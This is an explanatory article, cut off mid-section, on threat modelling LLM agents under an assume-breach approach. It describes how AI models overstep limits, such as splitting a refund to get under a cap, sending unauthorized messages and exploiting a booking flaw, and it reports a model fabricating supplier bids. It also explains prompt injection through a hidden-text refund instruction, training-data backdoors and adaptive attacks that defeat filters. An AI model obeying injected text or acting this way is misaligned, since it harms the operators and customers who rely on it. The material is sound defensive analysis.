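# Assume breach for AI systems: threat modelling when the model itself may be compromised

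## Assume breach and threat modelling before AI

Assume breach is the computer security practice of designing and operating a system as if an attacker already controls part of it, and judging the design by how far that attacker could get. The practice developed around office networks and cloud services. Engineers now also apply it to products built on large language models (programs that take in text and produce text), where the attacker may control the model itself. Nearly all the tools for this are older than the models, and they are easier to learn on an ordinary network or web shop.

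### From the perimeter to assume breach

For a long time, companies and governments put most of their security effort at the edge of the network. A firewall faced the internet, and anyone who logged in could reach a broad range of machines and files. An attacker who stole one password, or got one employee to open a malicious attachment, gained similar access and could move from machine to machine with little to stop them, which is called lateral movement.

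Debora Plunkett ran the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protects national security networks. On 16 December 2010, while WikiLeaks was publishing US diplomatic cables, she told a cyber-security forum that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more". Fox News reported that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". She applied this to the parts of a system as well as its edge, saying the country could not rely on any one component because an intruder might already have got into it. eWeek fairly called this "old advice", but it carried some weight coming from the NSA.

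Microsoft turned the advice into a routine. iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers* reports a talk by John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, who said his group had spent most of its money on preventing breaches and that he came to see he also needed a way to respond to them. The group set up a red team to attack Microsoft's own live systems and a blue team to detect the attackers and get them out. Nobody tells the blue team whether an intruder is a colleague or a criminal, so it treats every case as real. Walton wanted recovery to take hours, or days at most, and considered a team that took months to have failed. Microsoft's blog post *Red Teaming* (11 November 2014) announced a white paper on these exercises and on the company's "Assume Breach strategy", and described the practices as already many years old.

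A company that assumes breach should still try to prevent it. When Walton said in his talk, "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it," he was describing the exercises, which were meant to slow attackers down and speed up the response. That would be a bad policy for a whole company, and it isn't Microsoft's policy. Microsoft's documentation calls preventing breaches "a critical part of any organization's operations" and adds that a company must keep testing and supplementing its preventive measures. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) likewise presents its approach as an addition to perimeter security.

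The other mistake is to read the assumption as a belief that a breach has happened. According to Microsoft's documentation, the strategy came from watching other organisations suffer breaches despite every attempt to stop them, not from an actual breach of Microsoft's cloud services. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, writes only that a breach "may have already taken place without our knowledge". Someone who believes there is an intruder investigates, changes the passwords and takes machines offline, while someone who assumes breach carries on with business but builds the system so that those steps would work.

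### Zero trust, and what follows for design

Zero trust is the best-known attempt to build whole networks on this assumption. The idea dates back at least to 2004, when the Jericho Forum argued that a machine's location on a network is no reason to trust it. John Kindervag later coined the name at the research firm Forrester. The reference text is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network "viewed as compromised".

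In that definition, least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. Per-request means that the system decides on access for each request, not just once at login. When a program requests a file or service, a *policy decision point* evaluates the request based on who is asking, from what device and for what, and a *policy enforcement point* then allows or blocks it.

Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport. Every passenger passes one security checkpoint, and the airport then treats everyone in the boarding area as safe. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be made as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever they protect. In an airport, that would mean another check at each gate.

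For a designer, assuming a breach comes down to limiting access, separating components, and preparing to detect and recover.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its job needs, which limits what an attacker gains by stealing one. In January 2021 Alex Weinert of Microsoft described its role in Solorigate, Microsoft's name for the attack that reached many organisations through SolarWinds' network software. He said the attackers used broad roles, permissions beyond what a job needed, and abandoned accounts that should have had no permissions. Customers with tight access policies protected their key resources even when the attackers had got onto the network. His account is plausible, but he gives no counts, and Microsoft has an interest in the matter because it sells the products he recommends.

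Separation helps keep a failure in one component from spreading to the next. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) describes a scenario in which an attacker hides malicious code in a popular network product. The customer correctly installs the signed update, and the attacker's code comes with it. On a traditional network, the product is inside the perimeter and fully trusted. On a segmented network that blocks all connections except those explicitly permitted, the code still runs, but it probably can't contact the attacker, and it has few other machines to move to. The scenario is hypothetical, and the NSA offers no trial results for it. It is still relevant to language models because most companies that use one also get it from a supplier and can't inspect it fully.

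Detection and recovery need preparation because defenders can't investigate events that weren't recorded. Microsoft's blue teams collect the traces an intruder leaves, raise an alert, decide whether it deserves attention, establish how far the intrusion went, contain or evict the intruder, and restore the systems. Establishing how far the intrusion went may be the hardest step. In Securosis' *NSA Assumes Security Is Compromised*, an analyst responding to Plunkett's remarks approved of the approach but asked how anyone would carry it out, including how they would estimate the damage from incomplete forensic evidence and whether they would recognise source code that an intruder had altered.

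Assuming breach takes sustained effort. The NSA's 2021 guidance warns that access checks that used to happen once now happen continuously and need infrastructure to match. It also warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach is under way, and that much of the benefit is lost if they slacken. No team can treat every component with the same suspicion, so someone has to decide where to focus.

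### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is the usual method for deciding. A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what its builders will do about that, and whether they did enough. Adam Shostack, who spent years helping Microsoft's product teams with this work, reduced it to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he worded each one as he did:

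- "What are we working on?" A sketch on a whiteboard is enough to start with. Shostack warns against changing "working on" to "building", because a team may then feel obliged to analyse the entire system, including finished parts that are expensive to change.
- "What can go wrong?" The wording is plain on purpose, so that people who don't know the jargon can answer and nobody loses an afternoon to the definition of a threat.
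- "What are we going to do about it?" A team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to somebody else, for instance an insurer. Asking "how do we fix it?" would leave out most of those.
- "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

*What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by a group of practitioners, changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees how this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from whether a team improves over the years.

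To answer the question of what they are working on, teams commonly draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system's components, data stores and outside parties, and the data that passes between them. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues use five symbols in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for software developers. A circle stands for a process (a running program), a pair of parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a data flow, and a rectangle for an "interactor" (a person or system outside the design). A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees.

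In a diagram of an ordinary web shop, the shopper and the card company are rectangles, the shop's server program is a circle, and the product catalogue and order records are data stores. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries between the shopper and the server and between the server and the card company. Hernan and colleagues add some rules for spotting mistakes in the diagram. Data can't come from nowhere, so each store needs a writer and a reader. Data also can't move directly from a person to a store, so there must be a process between them. Anything across a trust boundary is drawn as an outsider whose behaviour the designer can't control, because "you don't trust what's on the other side". The shop's own web page may send only sensible orders, but an attacker can send other orders to the server without using that page.

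Once the drawing is done, the team looks for threats. The most widely known checklist for this is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created at Microsoft. Their paper *The threats to our products* (1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, and sorts threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each category with the security property it violates. The definitions below follow that chart, and the examples come from the web shop.

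| Category | Meaning | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | Authentication | A thief logs in to a customer's account with a stolen password. |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | A shopper alters the price in the order form before sending it. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record that would settle it. |
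| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | A visitor changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order. |
| Denial of service | Cutting off or degrading the service | Availability | A flood of automated requests takes the shop offline on the day of a sale. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities without authorisation | Authorisation | An ordinary customer gets into the page where staff issue refunds. |

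The team goes through the diagram element by element. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, a process is open to all six kinds of threat. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. Shostack's teams at Microsoft used to brainstorm instead, and he reports that some structure worked much better. The categories overlap. If an attacker deletes a salesperson from a list so that she can't register her sales, one reader will call it tampering and another will call it denial of service. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying about the label as long as someone records the threat.

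They also acknowledge that a team may deal with every threat to every component and still have an insecure system. Some threats appear only when components are combined, often because combining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on, and nobody can prove that a system is free of such threats.

Assume breach changes how the method treats data flows inside a trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues consider one such flow, between a program and its own database. They write that a strict theorist would not worry about it, since the designers trust both ends, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathize with both and recommend looking first at the flows that face the internet, without forgetting the others. A designer who assumes breach sides with the practitioner and goes further. She supposes that an attacker already controls a component inside the boundary,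 regardless of how, and goes through the list again from there.

### A product with a language model in it

A language model takes in text, called the *prompt*, and produces more text. Everything else in a product built on it is conventional software. The prompt includes the user's message and a *system prompt*, which comes from the company that operates the product and contains standing instructions, such as which subjects to deal with and what tone to take. Software can also add text to the prompt. In *retrieval*, it searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's message and adds them. The model retains nothing between sessions, so to provide *memory*, the software saves notes in a data store and adds them to later prompts.

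So far the product can only talk. To act, it needs *tool calls*, which are requests by the model that the surrounding software run a named function with given arguments, such as one that looks up an order by its number. The model only writes the request. The software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another tool call. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions this way over several steps.

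In an invented example, a retailer runs a support agent that handles 10,000 customer emails a day. The agent retrieves help articles, looks up orders, keeps notes between sessions, sends replies, and issues refunds of up to $2,000 through a payments service. A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived cracked. The software assembles a prompt from the system prompt, her email, any earlier notes about her, and the help article on damaged goods. The model responds with a tool call to look up the order, and the software returns a record of one $340 coffee machine delivered on Tuesday. The model then calls the refund function with the order number and the amount, and the payments service moves the money. Finally, the model writes a note for future sessions and an apology, which the software sends to the customer.

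On a data flow diagram, this model is another circle, with arrows to the order records, the notes and the payments service. The customers are outside parties, and the retailer has little control over what they send. Rose and colleagues make a related point about zero trust. They intend its principles for work within an organisation or with its partners, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on the general public. The retailer can still decide how its own components handle what customers send.

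In the web shop, the program that issues refunds follows rules that a programmer wrote. To misuse it, an attacker needs a bug, a missing check or somebody's password. The model in the support agent decides on refunds by interpreting text, some of it written by strangers. A stranger can put instructions in an email in the hope that the model will follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. Kohnfelder and Garg had already listed running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process as a form of elevation of privilege. They had in mind bugs that a programmer could find and repair, but the support agent has to read untrusted text and act on it to do its job. The design therefore has to change to account for a component that strangers can manipulate through the text it reads.

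## How a language model comes to act against its operator

A compromised model is one whose output serves an attacker or departs from its operator's intent, whatever the cause. Security teams worry most about text that a stranger has put in the prompt, as in the support agent example. But someone can also tamper with a model before the operator receives it. A model can also go wrong with no attacker involved, either by making a mistake or by pursuing its operator's goal in a way the operator would have forbidden.

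### Injected content

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives in the user's message, from indirect injection, where it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. An indirect attacker needs only a way to write something the product will later read, not access to the product itself.

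In the invented support agent, the model reads customers' emails for the retailer, so an instruction in one of them is indirect injection. Suppose someone complains about a late parcel and adds, in white text on a white background, that the returns department has approved a $2,000 refund and the assistant should issue it now. The software puts the whole email into the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it writes a refund call next. A more patient attacker might ask the model to record on his file that his claims need no checking. The software would then add that note to the prompt every time he wrote, long after the original email was gone.

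The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, starts with SQL injection, an older attack that does have one. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A badly written web shop builds each command by pasting in whatever the shopper typed in the search box. A shopper who types SQL instead of a product name can add his own command, and the database runs it because it receives one string of text and can't distinguish the programmer's part from the shopper's.

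The fix is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the shopper's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database determines what the command does before it uses the value, so it treats anything the shopper types as a search term. According to David C, this works because databases already distinguish between instructions, which the database engine carries out, and data, which it stores or uses in a query. The parameterised query only has to enforce that distinction.

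He argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The retailer's system prompt and the stranger's email are both just earlier tokens. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but in his view they are adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

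David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a component that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy gave the problem this name in a 1988 paper. A customer can't move the retailer's money, but the support agent can, so a dishonest customer gets the agent to do it. Programmers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C sees no equivalent fix for a language model, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and to consider not using a model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

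#### Does the argument rule out a trained boundary?

The argument falls short of a proof, and David C's hedges suggest that he doesn't mean it as one. "Predicts the next token" describes how a model produces its output, but doesn't limit what the prediction can depend on. Models learn to keep French and English apart very well, though nobody builds that boundary into them either. If the software labels each passage with its source, training could in principle teach a model to ignore commands in an email. This is harder than separating two languages, because an attacker can keep rewording the email until something works.

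OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents a set of training examples that teach models to prioritize the most trusted instructions, and reports that training on them makes models more resistant to prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews this kind of training, finds that it reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers have tested it mostly on models alone, not on deployed agents.

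Engineers can also change the part that David C calls inherent. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds a marker for data into the model itself. A model first converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. If the surrounding software labels a token as data, the model applies a fixed rotation to its embedding, so the word "refund" in an email gets a different embedding from "refund" in the system prompt. An attacker can't type anything that undoes the rotation. Averaged over several models, the share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The team used no examples of attacks in training, so the method could probably do better. However, the marker only indicates where the text came from, and the model still has to learn how to treat it.

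Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to supply the missing proof. They ask how reliably anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from the operator or from a stranger. If the two are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

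TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce the same spread of representations and 1 when they have none in common. A TV of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5%, and only a TV of 1 removes it. The paper also points out that a stranger's text has to influence the model's output, or the model couldn't answer an email, and that a message can be reworded in endless ways without changing its meaning. Training covers only a finite number of these rewordings, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

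This means that training can't guarantee perfect prevention, which is a weaker claim than that training must fail. Much of the proof also depends on an assumption that the two sources overlap. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but models work with words in context, where Pant and colleagues assume it. Their measurements on one small model are consistent with this assumption but don't establish it, and in their small test both models refused all five attacks. The property they prove unattainable also doesn't correspond well to resisting prompt injection. It requires that a model's decisions about refusals and tool calls stay the same when someone rewords a message without changing its meaning, so a model that obeyed every command from every stranger, however worded, would have it.

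Current models can mistake the source of a passage because its style outweighs its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers (probes) to read from a model's internal state which source the model was treating a passage as coming from. They trained the probes on identical web text under different source labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's. The probes still identified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct labels. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion about the source and 70% of the time where they found the most.

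Developers had trained the models to rank the labels on text, but the models could still give text authority because it sounded right. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks. That is a serious criticism of training so far, though it doesn't show that better training would fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable", which seems about right. Until someone can show that its model reliably separates the two, the retailer has to design its system as if the separation might fail.

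#### When the attacker gives no instructions

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no command to the model. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the claim is true, and a defence that makes the agent ignore such claims will also make it ignore real approvals.

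Suppose an honest customer and a liar send an AI support agent the same email asking for a refund on a cracked coffee machine, and the agent has no way to check the claim. Since the agent sees the same thing in both cases, it must issue the refund with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays the liar with probability *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. For example, an agent that pays 80% of such claims refuses 20% of the honest customers and pays 80% of the liars.

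Better evidence, such as a photograph or the courier's damage report, can help an agent tell such cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist, since that depends on what a particular agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That prediction is less certain than the proof, because retailers can give agents more ways to check.

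OpenAI has come to see injection in much the same way. The company wrote that the problem, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible lies. Filters that look for malicious text usually miss these attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a human employee would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

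### Poisoned training data and tampered weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web (*pretraining*), and then on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (*fine-tuning*). An attacker who gets text into either stage can try to plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they may not include the trigger.

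Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Even a tiny percentage of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three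 times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team compared perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable failure. The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

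The planted behaviour, answering a strange phrase with gibberish, would be a nuisance in a support agent, but the retailer would soon notice it. The team found a similar pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning so that a model would comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean data did weaken the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't plant a backdoor that made an agent misuse a tool, or test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do before release.

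Anthropic's own summary of the study says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into a particular developer's training data rather than writing enough of them. The result is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but much weaker evidence that anyone could plant a refund backdoor in a leading commercial model by putting 250 pages on the web.

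Fine-tuning is probably the more realistic worry for the retailer. Suppose the retailer pays a contractor to write sample replies to fine-tune its support agent, and the contractor includes some in which a customer who mentions a made-up loyalty scheme immediately gets a full refund. The finished agent might handle every test email correctly and still refund anyone who mentions the scheme.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes malicious code in the model's files, which runs when someone loads them, from a backdoor in the weights. Safer file formats and scanning address part of the danger from malicious code, but detecting a backdoor in the weights is still an open research problem. Editing weights directly is plausible, since Pant and colleagues describe a technique, known mainly from community reports,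 that does this to remove much of a model's tendency to refuse requests, without retraining. A company that downloads a model from an unfamiliar source is like the customer in the NSA's scenario who installs a signed update containing an attacker's code, but is even less likely to find the problem by inspection.

### Plain error

A model can also depart from its operator's intent because it misreads an order record, applies the wrong rule, or takes permission for one thing as permission for another. For example, a customer might write to the invented support agent about two orders, one that arrived broken and one that she has changed her mind about. The retailer's policy allows an automatic refund only for the broken order, but the model refunds both.

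Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured mistakes like this one. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do something it had authority to do and also to message someone outside the organisation, which it had no authority to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the first two models sent none and GPT-5.2 sent 12. In a separate test with 300 scenarios, a user gave the agent a job of limited scope and somebody then asked for something beyond it. Models that had seen no earlier requests complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After seeing some legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in just over 24%.

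None of these messages used a forged approval or any other trick, although many requests in the larger test were for actions an attacker might want, such as deleting or leaking data. Developers have since released stronger models. The improvement from a single explicit sentence also suggests that vague instructions were partly at fault, and the retailer can make those clearer.

Stronger models still make mistakes in customer service. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page describes a test in which a model plays an airline's support agent, with a policy manual, a simulated customer and tools for changing bookings and issuing refunds. On 29 October 2026, OpenRouter listed the best result as 79.9%, by Claude Fable 5. This score doesn't show that the model mishandles one customer in five, because 24 of the 50 tasks in the original version of the airline test have known faults in their grading or instructions,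 according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and a model can also fail a task by doing too little. But even a low error rate can cause trouble, since a support agent that handles 10,000 emails a day and makes a mistake in one per thousand makes ten mistakes a day.

### The assigned goal by unintended means

Sometimes a model does what its operator asked in a way the operator didn't want. Developers train agents to complete tasks, but a one-sentence goal leaves out most of what the operator cares about. The system card (a report published with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 includes a case from the same airline test. The airline's rules prohibited changes to basic economy tickets but allowed passengers to upgrade to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed. The model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. Each step followed the rules, but together they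 produced the outcome the rules were meant to prevent. Anthropic's launch announcement called the solution legitimate, though the airline might disagree.

In other cases, the model's behaviour is harder to defend. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports on an Andon Labs simulation in which models run a vending machine business for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182, and fabricated supplier bids during the simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Aikido in which an agent used a flaw in a simulated gym's booking system as a shortcut in nine out of ten runs. These simulations don't show how often this happens in real businesses, but they do show that capable models will sometimes behave this way when nobody is attacking them.

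Suppose the retailer tells its support agent to settle as many complaints as possible without involving staff. A customer is owed $3,400 for a damaged sofa, which is above the agent's $2,000 limit, so the case should go to a manager. The agent issues two refunds of $1,700 instead. It has understood the customer, the order and the amount, and it has settled one more complaint without involving staff, as instructed. A more capable model would make fewer plain errors but might well be better at finding workarounds like this.

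### Why a check after the model can ignore the cause

However a model has been compromised, it can affect the outside world only through its replies and tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic therefore argues that a check between the model and its tools can work regardless of why the model made a request. In his example, an agent can change the bank account that receives a merchant's money. The operator keeps a list of approved accounts outside the model's reach. If the model requests payment into an account that isn't on the list, conventional software refuses, whether an email misled the model or a trigger phrase set off a backdoor.

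Per-call authorization is a check, made outside the model, that a particular tool call with particular arguments is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated it without compromising a model. He wrote the bad tool call himself and passed it to the software, which changed the account only when the check was absent. He discusses only injection and tampered models, but the same check would also catch a model that had copied an account number wrongly or substituted a more convenient one.

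Employers already limit the harm that human workers can do. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and sometimes meets customers who lie or make threats. The employer's systems cap the refunds a customer can receive, and the cap works the same whether the worker was deceived, frightened or careless.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from the model's output, even indirectly, and the argument depends on this condition. If the retailer let the model maintain the list of approved accounts, an email that corrupted the tool call could also corrupt the list.

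The check does not catch everything either. Mellafe Zuvic says that his check does not constrain the text a model sends to a user, so the support agent could still promise a customer a refund she isn't due or give her bad safety advice about a faulty kettle. A tool call can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a customer falsely claims that his coffee machine is damaged and requests a $340 refund, the order is real, the amount is correct and the money goes to the card used for the purchase. Software that has only those facts can't distinguish him from an honest customer any better than the model can.

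The cause matters again once the retailer has to clean up:

| Cause | How long it lasts | What an investigator might find | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected content | Until the text leaves the prompt, or longer if the model saves it in a note | The text itself, if the retailer keeps emails and prompts | Remove the text and any notes based on it |
| Backdoor | Across all sessions, until someone replaces or retrains the model | Very little before the trigger appears, and perhaps no visible flaw in the weights afterwards | Switch to a model from a trusted source |
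| Plain error | As long as similar cases keep arriving | An action that doesn't match the order record or the policy | Clearer instructions or a more accurate model |
| Unintended means | As long as the goal rewards it and the opening exists | A pattern across actions that look normal one by one | Change the goal and close the opening |

A retailer that blocks a bad refund without finding the cause may see the same request again the next day. Deleting a suspicious email won't remove a backdoor from the model. If the cause is a poisoned note, replacing the model won't help, because the new model will read the same note.

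A goal-directed model is the hardest case for the argument, because it may act over many steps. A check that compares each call separately with the $2,000 limit allows both $1,700 refunds for the sofa. To catch them, the software has to add up what it has already paid on the order. Even then, it catches only the combination that somebody thought of, and a model that is refused can try another permitted route to the same end, such as a replacement sofa and a credit note.

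## How often attacks on models succeed, and whether the assumption is still needed

Checks outside the model cost money to build and can get in the way of honest customers, so an operator might reasonably skip them if its model almost never went wrong. Most of the published evidence on how often models go wrong concerns prompt injection. Reported attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and the same model can do very well in one test and badly in another.

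### What the rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. It depends heavily on who is attacking, how many tries they get, what the model can access, and what the testers count as a success.

Suppose a tester sends the invented support agent 100 hostile emails, ten versions of each of ten tricks. The model responds to six of the emails with a refund call. The payments service rejects four of these calls because the refunds exceed $2,000, and pays the other two. The tester could correctly report a success rate of 6%, counting refunds the model attempted, or 2%, counting refunds the retailer paid. If the six calls came from three of the tricks, it would also be correct to report that 30% of the tricks worked at least once.

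Mellafe Zuvic counts an attack as successful when the model attempts the harmful action. His test software blocks the action itself, so his rates measure how models behave, not how much money anyone would lose. He also compared a crude demand for a forbidden action with a message that presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task. The second wording raised the success rate from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 0% to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Testing only the crude version would have made Gemma look immune. For a Latin American model attacked in Spanish, however, the rate fell from 24% to 4%, possibly because the model had trouble with the test's format. These results all come from one author's collection of single-message attacks.

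The success rate also depends on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The retailer therefore can't apply a rate measured on coding tasks to customer email.

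### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences. Most of the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

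The automated attacks ran in a loop in which software proposed texts, scored how well each one did against the defence, and used the scores to produce better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and was trained further on the scores. Another bred variations on the most successful texts. A third, which the researchers found unreliable, used the target model's internal calculations to estimate which changes would help. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes themselves in case an attack had only fooled the scoring software.

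| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
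| Put a separate filter before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt got past Data Sentinel; up to 95% for MELON |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences in the table and 2% for MetaSecAlign. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any of its tool calls. Keeping this check secret gave little protection, since attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew about it.

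On a selection of cases that both people and software attempted, the automated search broke 69% and the human competitors together broke all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack could therefore still fail against a patient person.

The attackers had some advantages that a dishonest customer wouldn't, including plenty of computing power. The automated attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas someone emailing the support agent sees only its replies. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. They used each defence's own test, so the rates aren't comparable with one another. In the StruQ test, for example, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a particular phrase, which is very different from making an agent move money.

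A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is safe. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. They didn't test per-call authorization, so their results aren't evidence against it.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

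$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

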